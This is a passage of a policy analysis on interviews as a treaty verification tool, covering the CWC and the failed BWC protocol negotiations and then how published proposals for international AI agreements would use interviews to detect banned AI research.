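The trials are much weaker evidence about what interviews would reveal at a site violating the treaty. Pearson supported the visits and reports the trials' overall conclusions, but not individual questions or answers. The hosts had also agreed to take part and wanted the exercise to succeed. Employees explaining legitimate work to welcome visitors have little reason to lie. Australia's conclusion about deterrence therefore depends on a judgement about how violators would behave, which the trial could not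 test.

The European Union made a more modest case in a paper of the same month. It thought that a visit was unlikely to uncover concrete evidence of weapons work, but that inspectors might notice inconsistencies in what different employees told them about the site. These would be grounds for suspicion that a later inspection could pursue. This is a realistic aim for interviews, but inspectors need enough time to question several people separately.

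The EU also wanted only 24 hours' notice, partly to catch a violator off guard. Pearson thought short notice unnecessary for most purposes of a random visit, and argued that visits to clarify a particular point would work better if the relevant experts could be there. In interviews, short notice makes coaching harder, but the only scientist who can explain a fermenter may be away. Inspectors who suspect deception should generally still prefer short notice, because they could at least see that the scientist was absent and ask about it.

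### What 84 hours allows

Suppose investigators gain access to the castor-oil factory from the earlier sections, and its staff are available for ten hours a day. Eighty-four hours is three and a half days, or about 35 working hours. If one subgroup spends all of that time on 90-minute interviews, it can see 23 people. Two subgroups could see 46, but that would leave nobody to examine the purification unit.

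The 35 hours are an average. If the factory works from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. and the team gains access at 8 a.m. on a Monday, it gets four full working days, or 40 hours. If it gains access at 6 p.m. that day, it gets three, or 30 hours. If it gains access at 6 p.m. on a Friday and the factory closes for the weekend, the investigation ends at 6 a.m. on Tuesday, after a single working day. Under the BWC draft, the hours are consecutive, including weekends. The host state controls the journey to the site and gives the briefing, so it can influence when the period begins.

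If an interpreter repeats every question and answer in another language, an interview takes about twice as long, so the subgroup can see 11 people instead of 23. Simultaneous interpretation would be faster, but it takes more skilled interpreters and is harder to do well when the subject is the purification of a plant toxin.

The table adds two more delays. It assumes that staff become available only 24 hours after the team asks for them, which is the limit in the American template. That wait would use up the first ten working hours. The table also assumes that one interviewee in four needs a second interview after the host state has answered a disputed question in writing.

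| Assumptions, each added to those above | People one subgroup could interview |
|---|---|
| 90-minute interviews and no other work | 23 |
| Interpretation doubles the length | 11 |
| Staff are unavailable for the first 24 hours | 8 |
| One person in four needs a second interview | 6 |

A subgroup that spent half its time on records and equipment would interview three people. These figures are illustrative, but none of the assumptions requires the host state to break a rule. In the earlier illustration, ten employees knew of a violation and each had a 2 per cent chance of revealing it in an interview with an official listening. Interviewing six instead of all ten would cut the chance that at least one reveals it from 18 to 11 per cent.

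Written answers do the most harm when one question depends on the answer to another, such as when investigators want to know what the purification unit produces, where the product goes and who collects it. A slow reply holds up that line of inquiry, though it need not waste the whole day, because the team can interview other people while it waits.

If the host state objects each time and takes 24 hours to reply, the investigators have to wait a day for each answer before they know what to ask next. Suppose they gain access at 8 a.m. on Monday and submit the first question at 6 p.m. The replies arrive at 6 p.m. on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. The investigators learn who collects the product from the third reply, after the last working day is over and two hours before the investigation ends.

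Investigators could save some time by asking the most contentious questions on the first morning and submitting several written questions at once, including follow-ups to the answers they expect. Pausing the inspection's time limit while a reply is outstanding would remove the host state's incentive to delay, but neither the CWC's general rules nor the BWC draft provides for this.

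## How the biological weapons clauses were negotiated and abandoned

In April 1992 India proposed that inspectors should be able to interview any worker at any biological site. By August 2000 the draft BWC protocol limited interviews at a suspected site to relevant employees who explicitly consented, and let the host state object to questions on grounds of secrecy. The protocol failed despite these concessions. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would verify too little and put too many secrets at risk.

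### The expert study and the Indian proposal

At their 1991 review conference, BWC members set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study how inspectors might verify the treaty. The experts had to examine, from a scientific and technical standpoint, measures that could show whether a state was developing, producing or keeping biological weapons. Diplomats would decide later which measures to adopt.

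VEREX met four times in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 measures, which Pearson lists in his 1997 paper on visits. Twelve, such as studying satellite images and scientific publications, required no access to a site. The other nine, including interviewing, were on-site measures.

The experts assessed each measure by the quality of the information it provided, and by whether it could help distinguish banned work from permitted work and clear up ambiguities. They also considered staffing, cost, legal problems and the effect on research and trade secrets. An interview with an employee can often clear up an ambiguity quickly, but it raises legal questions that inspecting a fermenter does not.

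VEREX saw interviews as most useful alongside other methods. Its evaluation of auditing, the examination of a site's records, found "a synergistic effect in combination with interviewing", visual inspection, sampling and several other measures. Inspectors could use the combined results to build a picture of normal activity and judge whether everything was consistent. In its final report, in September 1993, the group concluded only that some combinations of some measures could provide useful information. These findings reasonably support including interviews in an inspection, but they give little indication of how much interviews would reveal by themselves.

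India's working paper of 9 April 1992 went much further than anything the later negotiators wrote. It would have allowed inspectors to arrive unannounced at any production or research site, declared or not, with full access. They could also "interview any of the workers in the establishment" and decide for themselves how many visits to make. The passage Pearson quotes contains no conditions about consent, host representatives or trade secrets.

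The Indian paper would also have given inspectors more freedom in their reports. They could have concluded that a site was in compliance, in incomplete compliance or not in compliance, or reported that the replies they received were inconsistent or ambiguous. But the working paper was not binding, and India did not have to explain how a drug company would react.

BWC members considered the VEREX report at a special conference in September 1994 and created the Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding protocol. Donald Mahley, one of the American speakers, said the protocol's measures should help strengthen the treaty by identifying discrepancies and providing a way to pursue activities of concern. Seven years later, he announced that the United States could not support the resulting draft protocol.

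### The facility clause, 1997 to 2000

The Ad Hoc Group's early texts came from the Friends of the Chair. Sir Michael Weston of Britain handled compliance measures, including interviews. The Group attached his paper to its report on the March 1997 session. Later that year Tóth assembled the first draft treaty by cutting and pasting from such papers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the BWC*. Peter Goosen of South Africa then took charge of a separate annex on investigations.

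The drafts record disagreements over the interview clauses anonymously, through square brackets and footnotes beginning "A view was expressed". Most of the changes can be dated, but the drafts do not show which government proposed them.

The table shows how the rules for a suspected site developed. Square brackets again mark disputed words. The last two rows come from the Friends' proposals for removing brackets, so some delegations may not have accepted the unbracketed wording there.

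| Draft | Power to interview relevant personnel | Consent of the employee | Lawyer or senior manager among the host representatives | Objections to questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1997 | The team "could" interview them | Not required | [Allowed] | [Employees could refuse to answer in order to protect secrets] |
| October 1997 | [A right to interview them] | Not required | [Allowed] | [The host state could object on grounds of relevance, national security or commercial secrecy] |
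| April 1999 | The team "may" interview them | Not required | Allowed | The host state could object on the same grounds |
| August 2000 | The team "may" interview them | Explicit consent required | Allowed | The host state could object on the same grounds |

The March 1997 paper already limited interviews to "relevant" personnel and had host representatives attend them, and neither condition was in brackets. India's idea of questioning any worker had apparently disappeared before detailed drafting began.

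A bracketed sentence in the March paper would have let employees refuse to answer in order to protect commercial or national security information. By October, in the first legal version of the clause, the BWC Ad Hoc Group had replaced this with a right for the host state to object to questions on those two grounds or as irrelevant. The procedure closely resembles the CWC's, so the drafters probably started from the CWC's interview clause and added the two secrecy grounds.

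The change matters because employees and governments do not always want to protect the same information. Under the March wording, an engineer willing to discuss a process could do so unless the government used its more general powers to protect secrets. Under the October wording, the government could object to individual questions, and the clause gave an engineer who wanted to stay silent no right to refuse.

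In October 1997 the entire facility interview clause was in brackets, as were the paragraphs on looking around, identifying equipment, reading records and taking samples. The brackets therefore do not show that interviews were especially controversial. The March paper is better evidence of how delegations ranked these methods. Some delegations wanted inspectors to read records or take samples only "as a last resort", but none had added those words to the paragraph on interviews.

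A more basic disagreement in March was whether the team could use its methods as it saw fit or needed the host state's consent first. Requiring consent would have let the host state veto interviews, making the details of the interview clause almost irrelevant. The wording on consent was still in brackets when the Friend of the Chair prepared the April 1999 proposals, which appear to replace it with a general permission for the team to carry out the listed activities.

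Much of the clause took shape in 1998 and early 1999. In July 1998 the Friend of the Chair circulated a 14-page paper, the BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Working paper on annex D, investigations* (1998), followed in August by two pages of changes to the facility rules. Negotiations were also speeding up. Pugwash's *Geneva meeting of the CBW Study Group* (1998), a report from an international network of scientists, notes that the Ad Hoc Group planned 16 weeks of talks for 1999, up from 11 in 1998.

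By April 1999 the BWC Ad Hoc Group was considering a proposed facility interview clause without any brackets. The clause no longer called interviewing a "right" of inspectors, and it allowed the host state to have a lawyer and a senior manager present and to object to questions on secrecy grounds. It also omitted an earlier sentence about basing questions on declarations and agreed lists. This was a small gain for inspectors, because in March some delegations had wanted to limit questions to those subjects.

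The requirement for the employee's consent was added last. It is absent from the April 1999 proposal but appears in the rolling text of February 2000, so it probably entered the draft between those dates. It could have come from governments concerned about employees' rights or governments that wanted to weaken inspections. It may also have come from the rules for field investigations, which had required consent since at least 1997.

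### The field clauses and the report

In October 1997 the draft rules for investigating an alleged attack required witnesses to consent, but bracketed text left open whether they had to do so in writing. By January 1999 the BWC Ad Hoc Group was considering simpler wording that required only consent. Another bracketed phrase would have also required the host state's agreement for interviews with officials and with staff of hospitals, drug companies and farming institutions, so a government could have blocked these interviews even if the witness consented.

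The same January text includes the interviewee's own right to object to a question, though the provision is still in brackets. It partly restored to witnesses what employees at suspected sites had lost in 1997.

Later drafts gave witnesses more privacy. In October 1997, the text on host representatives' presence at interviews with people who might have been exposed was in brackets, so at least one delegation had doubts about it. The January 1999 proposals had representatives attend every field interview and help where appropriate. By August 2000, witnesses could ask them to leave. This change, which applied only to field investigations, is the clearest case in the drafts of an interview rule becoming more favourable to the interviewee.

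Changes elsewhere in the draft also affected how a witness's answers would be handled. In October 1997 the final report on an alleged attack was to include the team's "assessment" of the host state's cooperation. By January 1999 this had become a narrower "factual description", which remained in the August 2000 draft. In mid-1999 the Friend of the Chair proposed a new paragraph requiring the team to give the host state copies of all information it recorded, if the state requested them. This would have let governments read the interview notes, and it came at around the same time as negotiators were making field interviews more private.

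The field interview rules do not seem to have been a major problem by mid-1999, when the BWC Ad Hoc Group received a list of passages in the investigations annex that needed attention at its next session. For field investigations, the list covered sampling, the size of the area, extensions to other areas and the timing of reports, but not interviews.

Between 1997 and 2000, the concessions on interviews at suspected sites mostly weakened the inspectors' position. Negotiators dropped a proposed right for inspectors, added two grounds for objection and then required each employee's consent. In return, they got a clause with few or no brackets. That had some value in a negotiation that needed every state to agree, but not every concession was necessarily needed to achieve it. The drafts do not show whether any government would have refused a protocol over the consent requirement alone.

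### The composite text and the American rejection

At the start of 2001, the Ad Hoc Group had less than a year to finish the protocol before its deadline, the review conference due to open on 19 November. The new administration of George W. Bush was reviewing American policy on the protocol. *Washington and the BWC Protocol Negotiation* (2001) described the American decision as potentially the most important of those needed to finish on time.

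American diplomats were still submitting text on the details of investigations in February 2001, during the review and five months before Washington rejected the whole approach. The United States' six-page *Investigations* (2001) is dated 22 February, and a five-page paper on field investigations followed a day later. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, also lists a South African paper on investigations from the same session. The titles and catalogue entries do not indicate whether any of the three papers would have changed the interview rules.

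Tóth's composite text of 30 March was about 210 pages long, compared with 343 for the rolling text. Governments discussed it at a session that ended on 11 May. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, reported that the mood on the last day was generally positive. Most delegations welcomed the text and supported it as the basis for further negotiations, but a few still preferred to work through the rolling text bracket by bracket.

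The next session opened on 23 July, and two days later Mahley told delegates that the United States could not support the draft. International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001), a State Department account, gives two main reasons: the protocol would not improve the U.S. ability to verify compliance, and it would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

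Mahley also ruled out amending the draft, saying that "no modification" would allow the protocol's mechanisms to achieve their objectives, according to another State Department report from International Information Programs. He told reporters that the United States would keep looking for ways to strengthen the BWC and hoped to have proposals ready for the November conference.

His two reasons help to explain why he thought changes could not fix the draft, since making inspections more revealing generally conflicted with protecting secrets. For example, removing the consent requirement from the interview clause would have helped inspectors find violations but increased the risk to companies and biodefence laboratories. Giving the host state more grounds for objection would have had the opposite effects.

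### The replies of the protocol's defenders

Supporters of the protocol thought the United States was judging it by too demanding a standard. They meant declarations, visits and investigations to reinforce one another and make a government less certain that it could hide a programme, not to prove that a country had no biological weapons. Pearson had similarly argued that routine CWC inspections might discourage cheats from using declared facilities.

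Supporters could answer concerns about secrecy by pointing to the composite text's access rules, which gave the host state the final decision, and to the trial visits of the 1990s, which had protected commercial information. The United States had also accepted a stronger interview clause in the CWC. It is hard to see why the weaker biological clause, taken alone, would have posed an unacceptable risk. An American negotiator could answer that a biotechnology company has more to lose from a careless remark than a chemical plant does, but the company's employees could decline to be interviewed and the government could object to questions.

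The argument over verification is harder to settle, partly because inspections that verify compliance poorly may still deter violations. In the earlier example of ten supervised interviews, each with a 2 per cent chance of disclosure, the probability of a violation fell only from 50 to 45 per cent when no one disclosed anything. Mahley could fairly have said that such interviews would verify very little.

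The same interviews have about an 18 per cent chance of exposing the violation. Let *p* be the chance of exposure, *G* what the government gains if it escapes detection, and *L* what it loses if it is caught. The government can expect to lose by cheating when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*. At 18 per cent, *L* must be more than about four and a half times *G*, and some governments might well decide that it is.

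Requiring consent for interviews weakens this deterrent. If five of the ten employees decline to be interviewed, the chance of exposure falls to about 10 per cent, and the loss has to be more than nine times the gain to deter a violation. The calculation also assumes that an investigation takes place, but the composite text required a majority of the executive council to approve one at a suspected site. A government with a veto in the Security Council, or a close ally there, might also expect few consequences from exposure.

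The defenders therefore had a good argument that imperfect inspections could be useful, but the benefit depended on how often investigations would happen and how severely other states would respond. Neither side could point to experience, because nobody had carried out an investigation under the protocol.

The negotiations did not recover. The Ad Hoc Group needed every delegation's agreement, and its July session was the last before the review conference. In December the United States asked the conference to end the group's mandate, and members adjourned for a year without agreeing on a final declaration.

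### Whether interviews helped to sink the protocol

Little evidence suggests that interviews were a major cause of the collapse. The State Department's summaries of the American reasons mention verification, security and business secrets in general, but do not single out interviews. The objection about secrets applies to interviews, but at least as well to visits, samples and declarations.

The Arms Control Association described the main disagreements over investigations in early 2000. Delegations had not settled how the executive council would start an investigation, or how a field investigation could extend to a suspect facility. They also disagreed about whether visits should cover undeclared sites. These questions determined whether inspectors could enter a site, so they came before any question about whom inspectors could interview there.

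The interview clauses were most likely abandoned along with the rest of the draft, so the American rejection is not evidence that governments found interviews intolerable. The clean wording suggests what conditions negotiators thought they needed to get interviews into a treaty at all, but it is not evidence that governments would have honoured the clauses.

### What exists instead

Without a protocol, the main international way to investigate a suspected biological attack is the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism. It dates from the late 1980s and covers alleged use of chemical, biological and toxin weapons. The Secretary-General can send a team drawn from experts and laboratories that member states have offered. In 2013 a team went to Syria, interviewed survivors and confirmed the use of the nerve agent sarin near Damascus.

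The mechanism has no equivalent of the facility investigations that the protocol would have allowed. A government that suspects a laboratory of developing weapons therefore cannot use it to have the staff questioned unless someone has alleged an attack.

UNODA's *Interviewing of witnesses/victims* advises the mechanism's experts to have one team member lead the interview while another records what the person says. Interviewers should ask clear questions, avoid leading ones as far as possible, and allow for cultural differences that might make people reluctant to speak. They should also follow up on unexpected answers and ask witnesses to sketch the area and, if possible, any munitions or markings they saw.

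This guidance is much more useful to an interviewer than the two treaty texts, which mainly set out what governments may do. A sketch is especially helpful because inspectors can compare it with the site and with other people's drawings. But the guidance leaves out several protections that the Ad Hoc Group spent years negotiating. Planners are to consider the consent of the state receiving the team, but the guidance does not mention the witness's consent or specify whether officials may attend.

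UNODA also advises that the team record all interviews and tell interviewees that it will keep the information confidential. "Record" need not mean tape, since the guidance assigns someone to write down comments. The difference can matter a good deal to witnesses, as the dispute over taping in Iraq showed. The guidance does not set out what would happen if the witness's own government asked for the notes.

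Negotiations on the BWC have resumed in a limited form. In December 2022 its ninth review conference created a working group, open to all members, to consider ways of strengthening the treaty. The group's agenda includes compliance and verification, scientific developments, national laws and help for states that come under attack. It can recommend legally binding measures, but only by consensus.

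Its mandate does not mention interviews, and as of late 2026 members are still discussing verification. An interview clause could have no effect until governments settled whether to create an inspectorate and when it could enter a site. If they get that far, the August 2000 draft is an obvious place to start, although its provisions for consent and secrecy objections were concessions in a bargain the United States never accepted.

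## What proposals for AI agreements say about interviews

At least five papers published between 2024 and 2026 propose interviewing people who work on AI to verify an international agreement. Most give the idea a paragraph or less. The papers leave open nearly all the questions that the drafters of the CWC and the BWC protocol had to settle. Where they go into detail, they disagree, especially about whether the interviewee's own government should observe the interview.

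### What the proposals would verify

The most complete proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computation anyone could use to train an AI model. It would also prohibit some research, because better algorithms let people build more capable models with the same chips.

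*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a follow-up, lists 28 mechanisms that could help verify a ban of this kind. Scher uses "restricted research" to mean research that an agreement prohibits, and leaves others to decide what that should cover.

AI research is harder to detect than a large data centre. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models required less computing power than eight high-end AI chips provide. An ordinary consumer doesn't own that many chips, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. Researchers tend to leave notes and code behind, but if they have deleted these, the best remaining evidence may be what they and their colleagues remember.

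The other three papers are mainly about computing on a much larger scale. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) covers ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers how to locate AI chips, rule out large training runs and check the results of model tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A project that size usually involves hundreds of people, any of whom might talk, whereas a banned line of research might involve five. These papers' optimism about interviews therefore does not carry over directly to a research ban.

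| Proposal | Who is questioned | Who asks | Setting | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Employees of AI developers | National or international inspectors | Regular meetings in person | Semi-structured |
| Scher and Thiergart | People working on AI development | International inspectors | A neutral place, with privacy and safety guarantees | About compliance |
| Baker and colleagues | Employees of developers, and possibly of their suppliers | Another state or a third party | For whistleblower programmes, private visits to a building the inspectors secure | Within a narrow, agreed scope |
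| Scher and colleagues | Researchers who have worked in restricted fields or now work in adjacent ones | The United States and China | The home state may oversee | Not specified |
| Scher | High-risk researchers and relevant officials | The agreement's verification authorities | The country of origin might oversee | Whether they did restricted research after the ban began |

### The clause in the draft agreement

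The draft treaty has only a weak provision for interviews. Article IX directs a technical division of the coalition to develop ways of verifying the research ban, which "could include" interviews. The United States and China would conduct them and the division would coordinate, but the division could also decide never to hold any.

If it did adopt interviews, member states would have to "assist in the implementation" of them. That might oblige a government to make its researchers available, though the draft does not state this. The draft also has no rules on consent, objections to questions, interpretation, or what happens when someone refuses. Scher and colleagues offer the text as an example for negotiators to build on, and they also leave much of the technical detail of other articles to future annexes.

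Article X of the draft subjects suspected sites to challenge inspections, which Scher and colleagues modelled on those in the CWC. A government would have 24 hours to grant access, and officials could inspect people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. The article does not mention questioning staff. Inspectors could therefore count the chips in a suspected data centre but would have no express right to ask an engineer what had run on them.

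They could try to rely on Article IX instead, if the engineer counts as a researcher in an adjacent field. A cooling technician would not count, although the paper's appendix on finding hidden chips names cooling technicians, data centre operators and hardware vendors as people whose interviews could reveal an undeclared site.

Getting into the site would also be harder than under the CWC. The coalition's executive council would have to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and its initial members would be the United States and China. Either could veto an inspection of its own territory, which no single state can do under the CWC.

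### Which people, and how many

Scher would concentrate on "high-risk" researchers, who are relatively likely to do important restricted research because they have the expertise and resources or because their permitted work is similar. This selects people by what they know how to do, wherever they now work. It would therefore cover people who had left an AI company, whom the CWC's right to interview "facility personnel" probably does not cover.

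Baker and colleagues look for witnesses by asking who would know about a violation. For a hidden data centre, they include construction and security staff, chip and energy suppliers, and people in finance, procurement and legal departments, as well as the researchers and the officials who gave the order. This is a better way to find witnesses, because a government can select its researchers for loyalty more easily than it can select all the construction workers and office staff involved. But the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business have around 100,000 employees each, so inspectors would have to choose whom to interview.

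Interviewing the core researchers is manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that leading AI conferences draw about 70,000 people. If a pair of interviewers can hold three 90-minute interviews a day for 200 days a year, they can interview 600 people a year. Nine pairs could interview all 5,000 staff annually, and 117 pairs could interview all 70,000 attendees. Interpretation would roughly double the staff needed, which would still be a small workforce for an agreement of this importance.

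Drawing up the list is more difficult, because a government could leave its secret team off it or send people who only pretend to do the job. Baker and colleagues suggest checking names against publications and social media, testing whether interviewees know what their role requires, and comparing the team's size with what is normal for the work. They also point out that an impostor could expose the deception. These checks would work fairly well for researchers with a public record, but less well for recent graduates recruited before they had published anything.

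Who conducts the interviews affects what a government will accept. In the draft agreement, American and Chinese officials would question each other's scientists. Baker and colleagues note that states may trust a third party more because it has less reason to steal secrets. They add that a third party would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence that major powers have. As a compromise, they mention a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries as interviewers.

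### Supervised or private

Both proposals for a research ban allow a government to oversee interviews with its own researchers, to prevent misconduct by the interviewers. Neither defines oversight, which could mean an official in the room, an official watching through glass, or a recording that someone reviews later.

The two texts also differ slightly on which government has the right to attend. The draft agreement refers to the researcher's "home state", while Scher refers to the "country of origin". For a researcher born in India who works in California, these could be different governments. The CWC avoids this ambiguity by basing the right on the site being inspected.

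How much harm it does to have a government official supervise interviews depends on who is breaking the rules. Scher considers three kinds of violator: secret state projects, established AI companies, and rogue academics or small groups. When a government wants to catch a rogue academic, its official's presence does little to hinder inspectors. But in a secret state project, the official works for the violator. Scher lists interviews among the mechanisms for uncovering covert projects, where supervision would do the most damage.

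Scher and Thiergart prefer interviews in neutral locations with guarantees of privacy and safety, though they do not explain what the guarantees would be. The Security Council demanded similar private interviews in Iraq, but most of the scientists never gave them.

Baker and colleagues give the most detailed answer to this problem, although they designed it for whistleblowers. A government would periodically send relevant staff to a building that the inspectors control, perhaps an office near the employees' workplace. Every visit would last the same length of time, so nobody watching the door could tell who had talked. Because everyone on the list has to go, employees would not need to draw attention to themselves by asking for privacy, as a witness would under the BWC draft's field rules. Wasil and colleagues, who credit Baker with the suggestion, also recommend regular interviews, because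 a determined government could block employees from contacting inspectors on their own.

Suppose 20 of the 5,000 researchers on the list secretly work on a government project. As in the earlier illustration, each would reveal it with probability 0.02 if an official were listening and 0.20 in private, independently of the others.

| Interviews held | Chance that at least one person reveals the project |
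|---|---|
| All 5,000, supervised | 33% |
| A random 500, in private | 33% |
| All 5,000, in private | 99% |

Private interviews with a tenth of the researchers are as good as supervised interviews with all of them, because each member of the team has a 2 per cent chance of revealing its secret either way. The real chance would probably be much lower, because a government would pick its 20 people carefully and rehearse them together.

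### Protection after the interview

The draft agreement gives people who disclose information more protection than the CWC does. It forbids retaliation, including dismissal, imprisonment and criminal action, against anyone who in good faith gives the coalition credible information about a violation. Member states would offer asylum to such people and their families. The rules are written for whistleblowers but cover researchers and employees in general, so someone who disclosed a violation in an interview should qualify. It is less clear that the rules would protect a researcher who took part in banned work from punishment for that work, which the agreement requires governments to penalise.

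Another part of the draft undermines this protection. Article X requires the coalition's technical body to pass all the information it receives to the United States and China, and not to "filter or withhold" any. The same article requires the body to keep whistleblowers' identities secret unless disclosure is strictly necessary. A Chinese researcher who reported a Chinese project would depend on the secrecy rule, but the draft does not specify which rule takes precedence. Even an anonymous report might identify its source if only 20 people knew the facts in it.

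### Open or fixed questions

Wasil and colleagues suggest semi-structured interviews, where the interviewer has a list of topics but can follow up on answers. Baker and colleagues would limit questions to a narrow scope agreed by both sides, to stop sensitive information from leaking. Governments could then learn from their own employees whether inspectors had pressed them for trade secrets.

The concern that interviews could reveal secrets is well founded. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge. Interviews under a research ban might reveal them to a rival government that the ban is meant to keep from learning them.

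But a fixed scope makes lying easier. Baker and colleagues expect interviews to work mainly by exposing inconsistencies between people who have agreed on a false story, and these inconsistencies tend to appear in answers to follow-up questions. An agreed list of topics, with free follow-ups within each, would weaken interviews less than an agreed list of questions. Baker and colleagues' wording allows either.

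They also describe a way for employees to check their employer's claims without showing inspectors the underlying data. The employer loads a computer with material such as its training code and a record of which projects used which chips. An employee reads the parts that concern their own work and tells the inspectors whether they are accurate. Representatives of both sides stay in the room but cannot see the screen, so the inspectors don't see the code and the employer doesn't see which parts the employee read. A specific confirmation or denial is easier to evaluate than a general assurance that nothing is wrong.

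The proposals disagree about lie detectors. Scher would fund research into the technology and use it on high-risk researchers and on officials likely to know of secret projects. Scher accepts that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable, but thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. Baker and colleagues agree that reliable lie detection would make interviews more robust, but decline to recommend developing it because governments could abuse it. Their position is stronger for now, because an unreliable machine would flag many honest people among thousands of researchers, and a government could use the result to discredit an inconvenient witness.

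### The precedents they cite

Scher supports interviews by noting that the CWC "explicitly grants inspectors the right to interview facility personnel". This is accurate but omits the conditions, including that host representatives are present and can object to questions. The right also applies only during an inspection, to people at the site. The CWC is therefore no precedent for using interviews to discover projects at unknown locations, as Scher wants to do.

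The commentary on the draft agreement instead cites the IAEA, whose inspectors may interview a site's operators when they visit to look for undeclared nuclear material. The purpose is a closer match because the inspectors are looking for something hidden, but they too question people at a site they have already entered.

Baker and colleagues call interviews a well-established mechanism, and Scher and Thiergart say they have "strong precedent". Neither discussion of interviews names the CWC. There is precedent for asking cooperative staff to explain their work, but much less for getting the truth from employees of a government that is hiding something.

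### How feasible the authors think interviews are

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of interviews as high and estimate that putting them in place would take less than a year, because inspectors have used interviews before and need no new technology. Most of their other methods would require years of research. Scher similarly calls interviews "straightforward to implement".

These judgements about how soon interviews could start are reasonable if governments have already agreed to interviews, but that is a large assumption given how the BWC protocol talks ended.

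Researchers are more cautious about what interviews would reveal. Interviews are one of six layers of verification described by Baker and colleagues, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. But they rate the effectiveness of interviews as unclear, because it depends on how well accomplices can lie. Scher and colleagues consider interviews very useful to a government searching its own territory for hidden clusters of 100 chips or more. For foreign inspectors, they rate interviews as only somewhat useful for clusters of any size, and not something to rely on. Scher's 2026 paper ranks interviews fourth of eight mechanisms for detecting covert projects, behind whistleblowers and two kinds of intelligence gathering, based on an informal weighing of costs and benefits.

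None of these ratings is based on a trial. A practice round of interviews at a willing AI company would be cheap and could at least show how much inspectors learn within an agreed scope and whether engineers accidentally reveal secrets. Like the trial visits to biological sites in the 1990s, it would show little about how people behave when they have a violation to hide.

### When AI systems do the research

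Interviews depend on people knowing what happened, and fewer people will know as AI systems take over more of the research. Scher expects these systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips but few or no human researchers, and a list of 5,000 scientists might not include anyone involved in it.

Baker and colleagues think some people would remain involved, such as the leaders who order the work, the staff who build and maintain data centres, and those who oversee the AI systems. If they are right, the most useful interviewees will increasingly be managers and technicians. The draft agreement's clause covers these people only if they are also researchers.

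They also suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could have this behaviour removed, but inspectors could interview the person who removed it.

### Auditors and evaluators

Instead of holding occasional interviews, inspectors could be based on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher cites this as a model for auditors inside high-risk AI organisations. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China could supply these auditors. Neither proposal specifies whether the auditors could question staff. In practice they would talk to people every day, and an engineer who chats informally with an auditor attracts less notice than one summoned by inspectors. The auditors would also learn many more secrets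 than an interviewer with an agreed list of topics.

AI companies already let outsiders evaluate their models without a treaty. Scher and Thiergart reviewed such evaluations in 2024 and found that they relied almost entirely on trusting the developer not to act adversarially. Testing a model does not in itself require speaking to the people who trained it. This access is also voluntary, so a company that dislikes an evaluator's questions can let the contract lapse, whereas a government that had accepted an interview clause would have to break a treaty to avoid them.

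## Writing an interview clause for an AI agreement

An AI agreement could adopt about half of the CWC's rules on interviews. The rules on the right to question people, written questions after an objection, recording refusals and using a mandate to limit questions would need only small changes to suit AI research. The rules on who may be questioned, who attends, what the host state may keep secret and how long inspectors have would need rewriting, because AI researchers can work almost anywhere and a single spoken answer can give away a valuable method.

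Published proposals for AI agreements contain little about these choices, so most judgements about the choices are inferences from the treaty texts. The table marks where a source adds support.

| Treaty feature | Does it carry over? | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Interview right held against the host state | Yes | Inference from the CWC |
| Written question after an objection | Yes, with a deadline | Inference from both texts |
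| Record of refusals | Yes, but it should be compulsory | Inference, with some support from Baker and colleagues |
| Mandate that limits questions | Yes, if it is specific | UNMOVIC's experience in Iraq |
| "Facility personnel" | No | Inference, supported by an example from Scher and colleagues |
| Host representative always present | Only for routine visits | Inference, supported by the record in Iraq |
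| Objections on grounds of secrecy | Only if they leave a way to answer | Scher on the nature of the secrets; the remedy is an inference |
| 84-hour visit | No | Inference from both texts |

### Features worth keeping

Only governments sign treaties, so an interview right has to bind the host state even when the interviewees work for a private company. To keep this commitment, each government would need a domestic law that let it order companies to release staff for interviews and hand over records. An AI agreement should also include the CWC's duty to provide necessary information, which the BWC draft's interview clause lacks.

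Employment contracts could also stop employees from answering inspectors' questions. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would void non-disclosure terms that limit protected disclosures, but those disclosures are reports of violations or other grave dangers. A researcher who explains a permitted experiment is not making such a report, so a contract might still forbid the explanation. An interview clause should override non-disclosure terms for every answer within the inspectors' mandate. Otherwise, employees of honest companies could have the strongest legal reason not to answer, because they have no violation to report.

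The written question is a useful fallback, but it needs a deadline, which neither treaty's interview clause sets. The reply should also name the files that support it. A government will usually know less about an experiment than the company that ran it, so without the files its written reply may just repeat the company's account.

The clause should require inspectors to record refusals, which they "may" do under both treaty texts. Baker and colleagues suggest two ways to treat a party that won't cooperate with verification. Other states could presume that it is hiding a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or the agreement could treat non-cooperation as a procedural violation. The second is better for interviews because an AI company with valuable secrets may have an honest reason to resist a question, and governments could respond to the refusal without guessing the reason for it.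 An individual's silence should not count as a violation.

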